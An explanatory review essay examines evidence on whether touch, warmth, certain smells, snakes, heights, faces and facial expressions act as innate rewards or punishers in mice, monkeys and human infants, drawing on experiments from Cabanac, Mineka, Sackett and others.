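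The value of this activity can also change in adulthood. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Neuropathic Pain Driven Loss in the Appetitive Value of Affective Touch*, Zain, Bennett and colleagues report that mice sought out light that activated their Mrgprb4 neurons, and still did so after an injection of capsaicin into the paw. They stopped seeking it after a nerve injury that caused lasting pain. The light was unchanged, so a change in the nervous system had made the signal less rewarding.

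The preprint *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* suggests that touch is also part of what mice miss when they are alone. For three days, a perforated divider let mice hear and smell their siblings but prevented proper contact. When the researchers removed the divider, the mice sought contact as eagerly as mice that had lived completely alone.

### Why the same temperature can feel good or bad

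How rewarding warmth is depends on body temperature. In *Physiological Role of Pleasure* (1971), the physiologist Michel Cabanac changed volunteers' body temperature by having them sit in warm or cool water, then asked them to rate how pleasant other temperatures felt on one hand. People who were too cold enjoyed warm water and disliked cold water, while people who were too hot had the opposite preferences. Cabanac called this kind of change in pleasantness alliesthesia.

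The hand was too small for a short test to change body temperature much, so the volunteers were not just reporting relief. Their ratings depended on whether the water would help bring the body back to its target temperature. Fever shows that the target matters as well as current body temperature. Someone whose fever is rising may shiver and want more blankets despite being hotter than usual, because the brain has temporarily raised the target.

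If the value of temperature is innate, genes must specify a rule that depends on the state of the body, as they seem to for salt. The rule makes warmth rewarding when the body is below its target temperature and punishing when the body is above it. This agrees with the entry for temperature in Rolls's table.

Warmth is also a reinforcer in the strict sense. Bernard Weiss and Victor Laties (1961) showed that rats in a cold room learn to press a lever to switch on a heat lamp. Rats don't naturally press levers to get warm, so this is instrumental learning rather than a reflex.

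It is harder to show that the rule is unlearned. Cabanac's volunteers were adults who had spent years learning that a fire helps when they are cold. Robinson and Berridge could test rats in a salt deficiency that the rats had never experienced before, but a similar test is difficult with cold because birth moves a mammal from the warm womb into cooler air. The best evidence is that warmth affects behaviour very early, as when it makes a smell attractive to young rats or draws infant monkeys to a wire surrogate. A newborn would have had to learn the rule within hours or days, and it is not clear how, since being cold is bad only if the infant already dislikes cold or something that follows from it.

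Warmth and gentle touch may partly share a pathway. *The impact of C-tactile low-threshold mechanoreceptors* found that activating the slow touch fibres made mice more attracted to a surface at 30°C, about the temperature of a hand stroking the skin. Laboratories are usually cooler than mice like, so mice may seek each other's company partly for heat.

### Who is touching

How much adults enjoy a slow stroke depends partly on who they think is touching them. Valeria Gazzola and colleagues (2012) had a woman stroke the legs of heterosexual men in a brain scanner while the men watched videos suggesting that the hand belonged to either a woman or a man. The strokes were of the same kind in both cases, but the men found them much less pleasant when they thought a man was touching them, and even the part of the cortex that first processes touch responded differently.

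Relationships and customs also affect which touches people welcome. Juulia Suvilehto and colleagues (2015) asked people in five European countries where on their bodies they would let various other people touch them. In every country, people allowed more touch from those to whom they felt closer, and strangers were largely limited to the hands. Customs differ, for example over whether acquaintances kiss when they meet, but people may accept such a kiss because refusing a greeting would be rude.

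People also vary in how much they enjoy gentle touch. Sailer, Hausmann and Croy (2020) point out in *Pleasantness Only?* that a pleasant feeling often, but not always, follows the firing of C-tactile fibres. Many autistic people dislike being touched, including in ways that others find comforting. These differences don't refute the claim that gentle touch is an innate reward, because innate traits can vary in strength between people, as the sense of smell does. But they do mean that a caress is rewarding only in some circumstances, whereas the taste of sugar is rewarding to a hungry infant in almost all.

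Touch can also make the person who provides it rewarding. *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats* found that after a human hand had repeatedly tickled rats, they came to prefer a place where they could find the hand. This preference disappeared when the researchers silenced certain neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to the hormone oxytocin. The hand had presumably become a secondary reinforcer, as the sight of the cloth surrogate did for Harlow's monkeys.

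Marina Aguirre and colleagues (2019) found that, in infants under a year old, slow stroking reduced heart rate more when the infants thought a parent was stroking them than when they thought a stranger was. But the one-day-olds in Sullivan's experiment learned from the touch of an experimenter they had only just met. Gentle touch therefore seems to have some value before infants learn whose touch to prefer.

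## Must people learn that rotten smells, snakes and heights are bad?

An animal tastes a poison or feels a burn only when the harmful thing is already touching it, but it can smell rot or see a snake or a steep drop from a distance. An innate dislike of these warning signs would be useful, because an animal that had to learn from a cobra's bite might die from it. But an animal could also learn to dislike them through milder experiences. A child might come to dislike the smell of sour milk after tasting it, or the edge of a bed after falling off it. The smell and the edge would then be secondary punishers.

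### Smells that mice avoid without learning

Rolls (2011) argues in *Chemosensory Learning in the Cortex* that taste is a primary reinforcer but most odours are not. An odour usually gets its value from the taste that comes with it. For example, some neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex respond to an odour paired with glucose but not to one paired with salt. When experimenters swap the pairings, these neurons gradually switch to the other odour, often over 40 to 60 trials.

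Rolls allows some exceptions, including pheromones and probably some odours of rotting food. He also mentions burning smells, but these may irritate the nose, so the irritation rather than the smell could be the punisher.

The best evidence for such exceptions comes from mice. When Ko Kobayakawa and colleagues (2007) destroyed the smell-sensing cells in the upper part of the nose, the mice stopped avoiding the smells of spoiled food and of TMT, a chemical in fox droppings. They could still detect these smells with the rest of the nose and could learn to avoid them. This is close to ideal evidence that a value is innate.

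Losing a single receptor can also remove an aversion. Adam Dewan and colleagues (2013) disabled the mouse gene for TAAR4, a receptor for a chemical abundant in the urine of many carnivores. The mice no longer avoided low concentrations of the chemical. As with the bitter receptor T2R5, they may simply have been unable to detect it.

Trimethylamine, which smells like rotting fish to people, attracts mice and repels rats. Qian Li and colleagues (2013) found that mice without the receptor TAAR5 were no longer attracted to it. Because closely related species can respond to the same molecule in opposite ways, an innate aversion in mice is weak evidence of one in humans.

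In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) traced how the mouse brain turns a smell into attraction or avoidance. They studied part of the amygdala that receives signals from the olfactory bulb. Mice explored a box in which a light stimulated this region whenever they entered one quarter of the floor. Stimulating the front of the region made them avoid that quarter, while stimulating the back made them spend more time there. As in the experiments on taste cortex, the mice's own movements controlled the stimulation, so stimulating the front acted as a punisher and stimulating the back acted as a reward.

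The researchers then silenced particular connections while the mice smelled either TMT or 2-phenylethanol, which smells of roses and attracts mice. When they silenced the neurons that connect to the nucleus accumbens, the mice were no longer attracted to 2-phenylethanol but avoided TMT as much as before. When they silenced the neurons that connect to the medial amygdala, the mice avoided TMT less but were just as attracted to 2-phenylethanol.

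Surprisingly, recordings from 345 neurons in the region showed which odour was present, but not whether it was good or bad. Howe and colleagues suggest that value depends on where the neurons send their signals. However, the mice did not react differently to good and bad smells while their heads were held still for the recordings, so the recordings may have missed some signs of value.

These experiments used adult mice, which had smelled food, bedding and other mice all their lives. Learning probably doesn't explain why they avoided TMT, a fox odor, since laboratory mice do not meet foxes. Learning is harder to rule out as the reason they were attracted to smells that resemble something in the cage.

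### Do people everywhere dislike the same smells?

If people learned the value of smells from their culture, people with very different diets and surroundings should disagree about which smells are pleasant. *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* (Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 225 people from nine communities, including hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of Southeast Asia, farmers in the Andes and city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand. Each person smelled ten odours, each a single chemical, and ranked them from most to least pleasant.

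| Source of the differences in ranking | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which molecule it was | 41% |
| Which culture the person belonged to | 6% |
| Individual differences and noise | 54% |

The researchers checked that their method could detect an effect of culture. When they rearranged the data so that each culture had its own order of preference, culture accounted for 41% of the variance. When they assigned people to cultures at random, it accounted for 2%, so the true effect of culture may be smaller than 6%. They also used New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other chemicals to build a computer model that predicted pleasantness from molecular structure. In every community, the model's predictions matched the community's average ranking better than a randomly chosen member's ranking did. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* reports that among 909 people,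 region explained a similarly small 8 to 10% of the variance across 12 qualities of smell.

However, groups can rank a smell the same way and still disagree about whether it is good or bad. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, asked 394 people in Scotland, Pakistan, Tanzania and Papua whether they liked 11 smells. Fish came last in all four groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average score was 14 among the Pakistanis but 48.5 among the Hadza, who live partly by hunting and gathering in Tanzania. The Hadza could answer only that they liked a smell, disliked it or were not sure, and the spread of their answers implies that nearly half liked the fish.

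Familiar smells were also more popular. Kowal and colleagues mention that familiarity was the strongest predictor of pleasantness in an earlier comparison of five cultures, *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?* (Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues, 2024). Familiarity may make people like a smell, or people may seek out and remember smells they already like.

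Arshamian and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether the shared preferences are innate, because people everywhere may have learned them from similar experiences, such as eating sweet, ripe fruit or falling ill from rotten meat. Studies of children are more informative because children have had less time to learn, though they learn some flavours before birth.

### When children become disgusted

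Young children seem to tolerate things that disgust adults. Paul Rozin and colleagues (1986) offered children unsuitable foods, including imitation dog faeces made of peanut butter and strong cheese. Of the children under two and a half, 62% ate the imitation faeces and 31% ate a whole dried grasshopper. Until they are about seven, children may also drink juice after an insect has been removed from it.

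These experiments mainly show that young children do not understand what is contaminated. The imitation faeces smelled of cheese, and a child may trust food from a friendly adult. In the 1950s, Marvin Stein and colleagues tested smells more directly, using synthetic sweat and faeces. Most children of three or four said they liked the smells, whereas older children usually did not. But young children tend to answer "yes" to questions, so they may say they like almost anything.

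Hilary Schmidt and Gary Beauchamp (1988) tried to avoid this problem by having three-year-olds give good smells to one puppet and bad smells to another. The children's choices resembled adults' for most of the smells, so disgust at smells may appear earlier than the children's answers suggested. Newborns sometimes grimace at the smell of rotten eggs, as Steiner reported, but they could be reacting to its intensity or unfamiliarity.

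Kowal and colleagues tested people as young as three and found no clear effect of age on how much they liked the 11 smells. But the study had only a 13% chance of detecting an age effect as small as the one they observed. It also did not include the smells of faeces, vomit or spoiled food, which are the most likely to be innately bad.

Disgust could start late without being learned, but parents usually begin toilet training at around two or three and often show disgust at faeces themselves, so children have a chance to learn it from them. The human evidence for an unlearned dislike of rotten smells is therefore much weaker than the evidence in mice.

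### How monkeys learn to fear snakes

In 1980, Susan Mineka and colleagues compared how ten wild-reared and ten laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys reacted to snakes. According to PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, most of the wild-reared monkeys would not reach past a snake for food, and even toy snakes frightened them. Most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly. If the sight of a snake were a strong innate punisher for rhesus monkeys, the laboratory-reared monkeys should have been frightened too.

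Rhesus monkeys can quickly learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether they would learn to fear flowers in the same way. They filmed monkeys reacting fearfully to snakes, then edited the film into two versions, in which the same reactions seemed to be to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Each of 22 laboratory monkeys watched one version over 12 sessions.

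Before and after watching the films, each monkey could take food by reaching over a clear plastic box that held a toy snake or flowers. Monkeys that had watched the snake films became slower to reach over the snake, and retreated, grimaced or clutched the cage more often. Monkeys that had watched the flower films still reached quickly over the flowers.

The second experiment used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, with another 20 monkeys. Some watched films in which a monkey feared the crocodile and was calm near the rabbit, and the others watched the reverse. Only the monkeys that had seen fear of the crocodile became afraid of it, and neither group became afraid of the rabbit. Both groups had seen the crocodile and the same display of fear, so the films had not simply made the monkeys nervous about anything that looked like a reptile.

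The results are good evidence of prepared learning, in which an evolved bias makes some associations form faster than others. The laboratory monkeys had never seen snakes, crocodiles, flowers or rabbits, so they could not have learned the bias from earlier encounters. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed in 1971 that prepared learning explains why phobias of snakes are more common than phobias of electrical sockets.

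It is unclear what the monkeys recognised in the toys, which did not move, hiss or feel slimy. Monkeys might inherit a fairly detailed template of a snake, or only a readiness to fear certain shapes or textures. Two pairs of stimuli are too few to tell which.

The other monkey's fear apparently made the snake bad for these monkeys. Mineka and Cook found that monkeys became distressed when they saw a frightened monkey, even if they could not see the snake that had frightened it. Those that could see the snake remained afraid in later sessions, and one session was enough for monkeys to acquire the fear. On this account, another monkey's fear is the punisher and the snake becomes a secondary one. Whether a frightened or threatening face is itself an innate punisher is a separate question.

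### Do human infants fear snakes?

People also seem to learn to fear snakes readily. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren't Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* describes experiments by Arne Öhman in which people received electric shocks while looking at pictures. The learned response lasted longer for snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms. But Cook and Mineka point out that other researchers had sometimes failed to replicate this result, and that adults have already heard a lot about snakes before being tested.

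In a 2008 study, Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache showed three- to five-year-olds nine pictures on a touch screen and asked them to touch the one that was different. The children found a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes, and they also found snakes faster than frogs or caterpillars. Bownds (2008) reports in *innate fear of snakes in young humans* that children who had never seen a snake, even in a picture, also found snakes faster. Later studies found that infants turn to snakes more quickly than to flowers.

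Hungry people notice food quickly, so noticing something quickly does not mean finding it bad. To look for a bodily reaction, Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, showed six-month-olds pictures of spiders and flowers, matched for colour, size and brightness. They measured the infants' pupils, which widen with arousal as well as in dim light. On average, the pupils widened by 0.14 millimetres for spiders and 0.03 for flowers.

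The results for snakes were less consistent. When the same 16 infants saw both snakes and fish, their pupils widened by 0.16 millimetres for each. The researchers suspected that the infants' reaction to the snakes had carried over to the fish, so they showed snakes to one new group of 16 and fish to another. Pupils widened by an average of 0.29 millimetres in the snake group and 0.17 in the fish group, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). In a commentary on the study, Denzer (2018) disputes both that spiders and snakes were important threats to our ancestors and that wider pupils indicate fear. The second objection is especially strong, because pleasant things can also widen the pupils. In one study that Hoehl and colleagues cite, infants' pupils widened more for happy faces than for fearful ones.

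To distinguish fear from interest, Cat Thrasher and Vanessa LoBue (2016) measured startle and heart rate in infants aged six to nine months. The infants watched films of snakes and elephants paired with a happy or frightened voice, and were sometimes startled. People usually blink harder at a sudden noise if they are already afraid, but the infants startled less during the snake films than during the elephant films, the opposite of what fear should produce. Their hearts also beat more slowly when the snakes were paired with a frightened voice, and a slower heartbeat usually indicates attention. Hoehl and colleagues note that the films differed in colour and brightness, but the results provide no evidence that the infants feared the snakes.

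LoBue and colleagues (2013) also let young children play in a room containing live animals in tanks. The children approached the snake and the spider about as readily as the hamster and the fish. The children may have been both interested and slightly afraid, but an innate punisher should at least have made them stay away.

### Heights and approaching objects

Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk (1960) tested infants' reactions to heights with the visual cliff, a table with a strong glass top. A patterned surface lay directly beneath one half of the glass and on the floor beneath the other, so the second half looked like a drop. They placed 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months on a board between the two halves, and the infants' mothers called to them from each side. All 27 infants who left the board crawled onto the shallow side at least once, but only three crawled over the apparent drop.

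These infants could already crawl, so they might have learned about edges by falling. Some animals clearly do not need to learn this way. Chicks avoid the deep side within a day of hatching, and newborn goats avoid it as soon as they can stand. Walk and Gibson also found that rats raised in the dark avoided it when they first came into the light, so rats probably do not learn to avoid drops by seeing them.

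Experience of moving around changes how human infants react to a drop. Joseph Campos and colleagues lowered infants who could not yet crawl towards the glass on the deep side. The infants' hearts slowed, which suggests that they noticed the drop but were not afraid of it. In infants who had been crawling for some time, the heart sped up. But infants who have crawled for longer are usually also older, so this comparison alone cannot show that crawling caused the change.

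To address this problem, Audun Dahl and colleagues (2013) took infants who could not yet crawl and randomly assigned some of them to practise driving a small motorised cart. After about three weeks, these infants' hearts beat faster over the drop, but the other infants' hearts did not. Children strapped into a cart do not fall, so the infants probably had not learned to associate heights with pain. Campos and his colleagues think that moving around teaches infants to use what they see to keep their balance, and that a drop alarms them because it removes the visual information they rely on.

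If this explanation is correct, wariness of heights resembles the mallard ducklings' response to the adult call. It depends on experience, but not on experience that pairs heights with harm. Other evidence suggests that infants may simply be learning what their bodies can do. Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph (2013) found that experienced crawlers usually refused to go over a real drop of 90 centimetres, but many new walkers of the same age stepped straight over it and had to be caught. Infants who avoid a drop also often explore its edge cheerfully, so avoiding a fall is different from being afraid of heights, and the visual cliff mostly measures avoidance.

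An approaching object produces a quicker reaction. Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister (2013) showed mice a dark disc expanding on a screen overhead, like the shadow of a diving bird. Most mice immediately ran to a shelter or froze, even the first time they saw it. Laboratory mice do not meet birds of prey, but they may have learned to fear the human hands that reach down to pick them up. Such learning cannot be why newly hatched chicks also flee from an expanding disc.

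Running from the disc is more flexible than a reflex. Ruben Vale and colleagues (2017) found that mice run to where they remember the shelter being, even if the shelter has moved. But this does not show that mice would learn a new action to prevent the disc from appearing, which would be the best evidence that the disc is a punisher.

Human infants blink at expanding shapes from about one month. Early researchers also reported that young infants pulled their heads back in defence. Albert Yonas and colleagues later found that infants tilt their heads back to follow the shape's rising top edge, even when the shape is not on a collision course. The blink is still good evidence of an early protective response, but it may be only a reflex.

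### Innate punishers, attention and prepared learning

An adult's fear of snakes could have developed in several ways. If the sight of a snake is an innate punisher, a child should dislike the first one they see and work to get away from it. If people only have an innate tendency to attend to snakes, the child will look at one sooner or for longer than at other things, without finding it good or bad. If people are prepared to learn this fear, the child may be indifferent to a snake until it bites or a parent screams, and afraid of it from then on.

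The bias in prepared learning seems to be specific to learning fear, not a result of greater attention. An animal learns more about things it looks at, so paying more attention to snakes would help it learn anything about them, including that they predict food. But Cook and Mineka report that monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers signalled a reward as when toy snakes did.

Prepared learning still requires genes to specify something about snakes, since the animal must treat them differently from flowers, but it does not require a separate punisher for every danger. The pain of a bite or the sight of a frightened companion can teach an animal that snakes are bad, and can teach it about many other threats too. For humans and rhesus monkeys, the evidence fits prepared learning better than Rolls's suggestion that the sight of a snake is itself a primary punisher.

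## Are faces and facial expressions innate rewards and punishers?

Rolls lists smiles as primary rewards and threatening faces as primary punishers. For this to be true, infants must pick out faces, tell expressions apart, and find some expressions good and others bad without having learned to. Some of this could be innate and the rest learned. For example, an infant might be born with a tendency to look at faces, but learn that smiles are good because people smile while they feed and cuddle it. The smile would then be a secondary reinforcer, even if the infant had looked at faces from birth.

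### Do newborns look for faces?

Carolyn Goren and colleagues (1975) tested 40 newborns at a median age of nine minutes, before they had had much chance to see a face. An experimenter slowly moved a head-shaped board in an arc in front of each infant. The infants turned their eyes and heads further to follow a board with a simple drawing of a face than to follow a blank board or one with the same features jumbled up.

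Many psychologists doubted this result until Mark Johnson and colleagues (1991) repeated the experiment with infants in their first hour of life. These infants also preferred to follow the face, but the preference declined during the second month. Johnson and John Morton proposed that newborns have a crude face detector that directs their gaze, so that other parts of the brain can learn about faces.

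The detector may not be specific to faces. Francesca Simion and her colleagues found that newborns look longer at patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the patterns look nothing like a face. Teresa Farroni and colleagues (2005) found that newborns preferred an upright face-like pattern only if its features were darker than the background, as eyes and mouths usually are. These simple preferences would often lead newborns to look at faces without genes having to specify a detailed picture of a face. Something similar may be true of monkeys. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* points out that monkeys tend to look at small round shapes whether or not they are part of a face.

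Vincent Reid and colleagues (2017) tested whether the preference for faces exists before birth. They shone three dots of light through the mothers' abdomens at 39 fetuses about 34 weeks into pregnancy. The fetuses turned towards the dots 40 times when the dots were arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and 14 times when the pattern was upside down. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2018) criticised the study's methods and statistical analysis. Tissue also scatters light, so it is hard to know how clearly the fetuses saw the dots. The evidence from newborns is much stronger.

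Infants also learn about particular faces within hours of birth. *Mouth Movements as Possible Cues of Social Interest at Birth* (Guellai and Streri, 2022) describes an experiment in which some mothers talked to their newborns and others did not. About seven hours after birth, only the infants whose mothers had talked to them looked longer at their mother than at a stranger. They may have known her voice from the womb, so her face could have gained some value by association with it. Even a day-old infant's preference for a face may therefore be partly learned.

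### Monkeys that had never seen a face

In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) separated infant Japanese macaques from their mothers at birth and had them raised for 6 to 24 months by human carers who hid their faces. When first shown photographs of faces, the monkeys preferred these to photographs of objects. They could also tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey.

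The monkeys then saw only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. Afterward, they could easily tell apart faces of the species they had seen, but had great difficulty with those of the other species. Experience had therefore narrowed an ability they already had.

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) concludes instead that monkeys need to see faces to develop face patches, areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. The researchers raised three macaques with carers who wore welders' masks so that the monkeys wouldn't see their faces, then scanned the monkeys' brains. Responses to faces were weak and inconsistent where face patches normally form, but the areas for hands, bodies and scenes were normal. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the responses to faces remained weaker than in other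 monkeys even after the three began seeing faces.

Both results can be true because monkeys do not need face patches to look at faces. Normally reared monkeys develop the patches gradually over their first five or six months, but Arcaro and colleagues found that the monkeys prefer looking at faces before the patches have developed. The early preference must depend on some other part of the visual system. Repeatedly looking at faces could then shape the cortex into face patches. A monkey that never sees a face would keep the early preference but lack the patches.

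However, this does not explain why the monkeys also behaved differently. When Arcaro and colleagues tracked where their monkeys looked, the monkeys raised without faces showed no preference for faces and looked more at hands. The researchers concluded that looking at faces is not innate. These monkeys may have preferred hands because they had watched gloved hands bring them food and toys for months. A weak innate preference for faces might make a face more interesting than an ordinary object, but not more interesting than a hand. The difference could also be due to the species, or to chance, since Arcaro and colleagues studied only three monkeys.

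*Face processing in animal models*, a review, favours the idea of a coarse innate representation of faces that experience quickly refines. It reports that rhesus macaques with no previous exposure to faces responded to them at three weeks old. Together with the experiments on human newborns, this makes an innate tendency to look at faces likely. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) also describe genetic influences on how people recognise faces. However, people could recognise faces well, or turn to follow them, without finding them rewarding.

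### Can newborns tell expressions apart?

Tiffany Field and colleagues (1982) had an adult make happy, sad and surprised faces at newborns about 36 hours old. The infants gradually lost interest in each expression and looked more when it changed. An observer who could see only the infant guessed the adult's expression more often than expected by chance, which suggested that the infants were copying it.

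Researchers now disagree about whether newborns imitate. Guellai and Streri treat imitation as well established. But Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants four times between one and nine weeks of age and found no evidence that they copied any of 11 gestures, including happy and sad faces.

Farroni and colleagues (2007) found that newborns looked longer at a happy face than at a fearful one but did not distinguish fearful faces from neutral ones. They suggested that the infants might have learned to prefer happy faces in the few days since birth. Newborns may also notice a difference in mouth shape without recognising it as part of an expression.

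Infant monkeys do not at first respond differently to different facial expressions. *Experience-independent sex differences in newborn macaques* reports that monkeys two to three weeks old, which had never seen an adult monkey's threat or fear expression, looked about equally at different expressions. *Early experience affects the strength of vigilance for threat in rhesus monkey infants* (Mandalaywala, Parker and Maestripieri, 2014) reports that infants in free-ranging groups paid no special attention to threatening monkeys at three months but did at nine months.

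According to *Subcortical Facilitation of Behavioral Responses to Threat*, human infants by eight months notice threatening images, such as angry faces, faster than pleasant or neutral ones. But as with snakes, infants may notice angry faces quickly without finding them unpleasant. They have also seen many faces by that age, so the response may be learned.

### Sackett's monkeys and the threat pictures

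The most direct test of whether an expression has unlearned value is an experiment by Gene Sackett (1966). He raised eight rhesus monkeys alone from birth until they were nine months old. The only other monkeys they saw were in colour slides, which Sackett began projecting onto a wall of the cage when they were about two weeks old. Some slides showed monkeys that were threatening, playing, exploring or frightened. Others showed infant monkeys, or no monkeys.

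Sackett recorded how the monkeys reacted to each kind of slide, including signs of disturbance such as huddling, rocking and backing away. In some sessions, the monkeys could also turn on a slide by touching a lever, so Sackett could measure whether they would work to see it.

The monkeys explored, played and called most when they saw slides of infants or of threatening monkeys. At first, the threat slides did not frighten them much. But between about 80 and 120 days of age, the monkeys were often disturbed by these slides and rarely touched the lever that turned the slides on. The disturbance later subsided.

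The monkeys could not have learned to fear the slides from being attacked, because they had never met another monkey. They had also seen threat slides for about two months without anything bad happening, which should have made the slides less frightening, not more. Sackett concluded that the sight of a threatening monkey triggers an inborn fear that appears at a certain stage of development.

The fear appeared at a plausible age. Puralewski (2026) cites earlier work showing that infant rhesus monkeys begin to adapt their defensive behaviour to the kind of threat at around two to four months, which corresponds to about 9 to 12 months in humans. Cats have a similar delayed response. Macmillan's *Innate Releasing Mechanism in Cats* reports that at about six weeks old, kittens begin to arch their backs and raise their fur at a picture of a cat in a threatening posture, even if they have never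 seen the posture. A scrambled version of the picture has no effect.

Sackett did not use scrambled threat slides, so it is unclear whether the monkeys feared the expression as a whole or just the staring eyes, the open mouth or the posture. General wariness of strangers is a less likely explanation, because it should have made them avoid the other slides of monkeys too.

The drop in lever touching is better evidence that the threat slide was a punisher than the huddling, which could be a reflex. But the monkeys may have touched the lever less because they had lost interest in the slides, or because fear made them less active. A stronger test would have been whether they learned to touch a lever to turn the threat slide off.

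Eight monkeys is also a small sample, and monkeys raised alone often behave abnormally. However, isolation does not necessarily make monkeys react more strongly to pictures. *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys* (Wood, Mason and Kenney, 1979) found that monkeys raised with inanimate surrogates looked at slides less often and for less time than monkeys raised with dogs.

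Sackett's results give less support to the idea that frightened faces are innate punishers. Slides of frightened monkeys did not disturb his isolated monkeys the way slides of threatening monkeys did, although seeing a frightened monkey was enough to teach Mineka's monkeys to fear snakes. The slides may not have been a fair test, because still photographs lack the sounds and movements of a real frightened animal. Another possible explanation is that monkeys need some experience of each other before another monkey's fear becomes a punisher.

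### How experience affects monkeys' responses to expressions

Monkeys reared in isolation do not understand facial expressions as well as other monkeys. Robert Miller and colleagues (1967) tested this with pairs of monkeys. One monkey could see a signal that a shock was coming but could not prevent it. The other had a lever that would prevent the shock, but could see only its partner's face on a television screen. Monkeys that had grown up with others learned to use their partner's expression as a warning, but those reared in isolation did not.

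The result is compatible with Sackett's, because the isolated monkeys may have found the frightened face unpleasant without learning what it predicted. They may also have been too disturbed to learn the task, as Melzack's isolated dogs may have been.

*Maternal care predicts facial expression processing in macaques* (O'Callaghan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by studying 83 macaques that had grown up with their mothers. The researchers showed the monkeys pictures of faces and recorded where they looked. When a screaming face appeared beside a neutral one, the monkeys spent only 43% of their looking time on the scream. They looked about equally at threatening and neutral photographs, but when the faces were computer-generated, they looked longer at stronger threats.

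The researchers combined several such tests into a score for how well each monkey distinguished expressions. Among the 40 monkeys with records of their early care, those whose mothers had groomed and cradled them more scored higher. O'Callaghan and colleagues conclude that the perception of expressions is not innate in macaques.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The links with grooming and cradling were only just statistically significant (p = 0.046 and p = 0.048), and genes inherited from the mother, rather than her care, could explain them. The score measures how well monkeys tell expressions apart, not how good or bad they find them. A monkey might be born disliking a clear threat but still need experience to recognise a subtle one.

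*Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys* provides firmer evidence that experience plays a role. Researchers randomly assigned some infant monkeys to extra sessions in which a human carer looked into their eyes and smacked their lips, a friendly expression among macaques. At two months, these monkeys showed more social interest than monkeys that had received only extra handling, so touch alone does not explain the effect. But early contact with faces might make faces more rewarding, or it might only help infants learn to interact.

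### Smiles as rewards for infants

Several experimenters have tested whether an adult's smile and attention can reinforce an infant's behaviour. Brackbill (1958) studied eight infants aged three and a half to four and a half months. Whenever an infant smiled, she smiled back, talked to it, picked it up and cuddled it. The infants smiled more often while she responded this way and less often after she stopped.

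Harriet Rheingold and colleagues (1959) found a similar result with 21 three-month-olds living in an institution. Each time an infant made a sound, an adult smiled broadly, said "tsk, tsk, tsk" and lightly touched the infant's belly. Over two days, the number of sounds the infants made nearly doubled. The number fell when the adult leaned over them with a blank face.

As in the sucking experiments, the adult may have made the infants more vocal just by exciting them. Paul Weisberg (1963) therefore included a group that received the same attention regardless of what they did. Only the infants whose sounds brought the attention became more vocal. But Kathleen Bloom and Anne Esposito (1975) found that attention increased infants' sounds just as much when the attention did not depend on the sounds.

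Claire Poulson (1983) compared periods in which parents responded to their infants' sounds with periods in which they responded only when the infants did something else. The infants, who were about three months old, made more sounds when sounds brought a response. They received attention in both conditions, so excitement from attention cannot easily explain the difference. Social attention can therefore reinforce infants' behaviour by that age.

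None of these experiments shows that the smile itself was the reward. Rheingold and colleagues always combined the smile with a voice and a touch, and gentle touch is a plausible primary reinforcer on its own. To test the smile alone, an experimenter would need to respond to some arbitrary action with a silent smile in one group of infants and a silent neutral face in another.

Even a successful test of this kind would not show whether the smile's value is innate or learned. An infant who feeds eight times a day has fed more than 700 times by three months, usually within sight of someone's face. If that person often smiles, the infant has had many chances to associate smiles with milk, warmth and touch. Robert Wahler (1967) found that mothers were more effective than strangers at reinforcing three-month-olds' smiles, as one would expect if some of the value is learned. However, the infants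 in Rheingold's experiment worked for the attention of people who had never fed them, so any learned value must have spread from familiar faces to new ones.

Two-month-olds also become less cheerful when an adult stops responding to them and keeps a blank face, but by that age they may already have learned to expect a response.

By 12 months, expressions strongly affect what infants do. James Sorce and colleagues (1985) placed infants on a visual cliff with a drop of only 30 centimetres, while their mothers held a particular expression on the other side. When the mother smiled, 14 of 19 infants crossed, but when she looked afraid, none of 17 did. The infants were using her face to decide whether the drop was safe, but a year is long enough to learn what a mother's expressions predict.

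### Do people everywhere recognise the same expressions?

Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen (1971) tested the Fore of highland New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders. The researchers told each person a short story, for example about someone whose child had died, and asked which of several photographs of Western faces matched it. The Fore usually chose the face that Americans would choose, although they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Leppanen and Nelson (2009) say the discovery of universal expressions revived scientific interest in how people recognise emotions.

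The stories and the short list of photographs may have made people seem to agree more than they did. In 2014, Maria Gendron, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues asked Himba people in a remote part of Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles by emotion, without telling them which emotions to look for. The Himba did not produce the piles that Ekman's theory predicts, and they often described what the faces were doing, such as laughing or looking, instead of naming an emotion. In her notes *Facial configurations in monkeys and apes*, Barrett also argues that neither monkeys nor apes clearly have one expression for each emotion.

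Carlos Crivelli and colleagues (2016) found a sharper disagreement in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. Most Westerners think a gasping face with wide eyes shows fear, but the Trobrianders in the study more often thought it showed anger or a threat.

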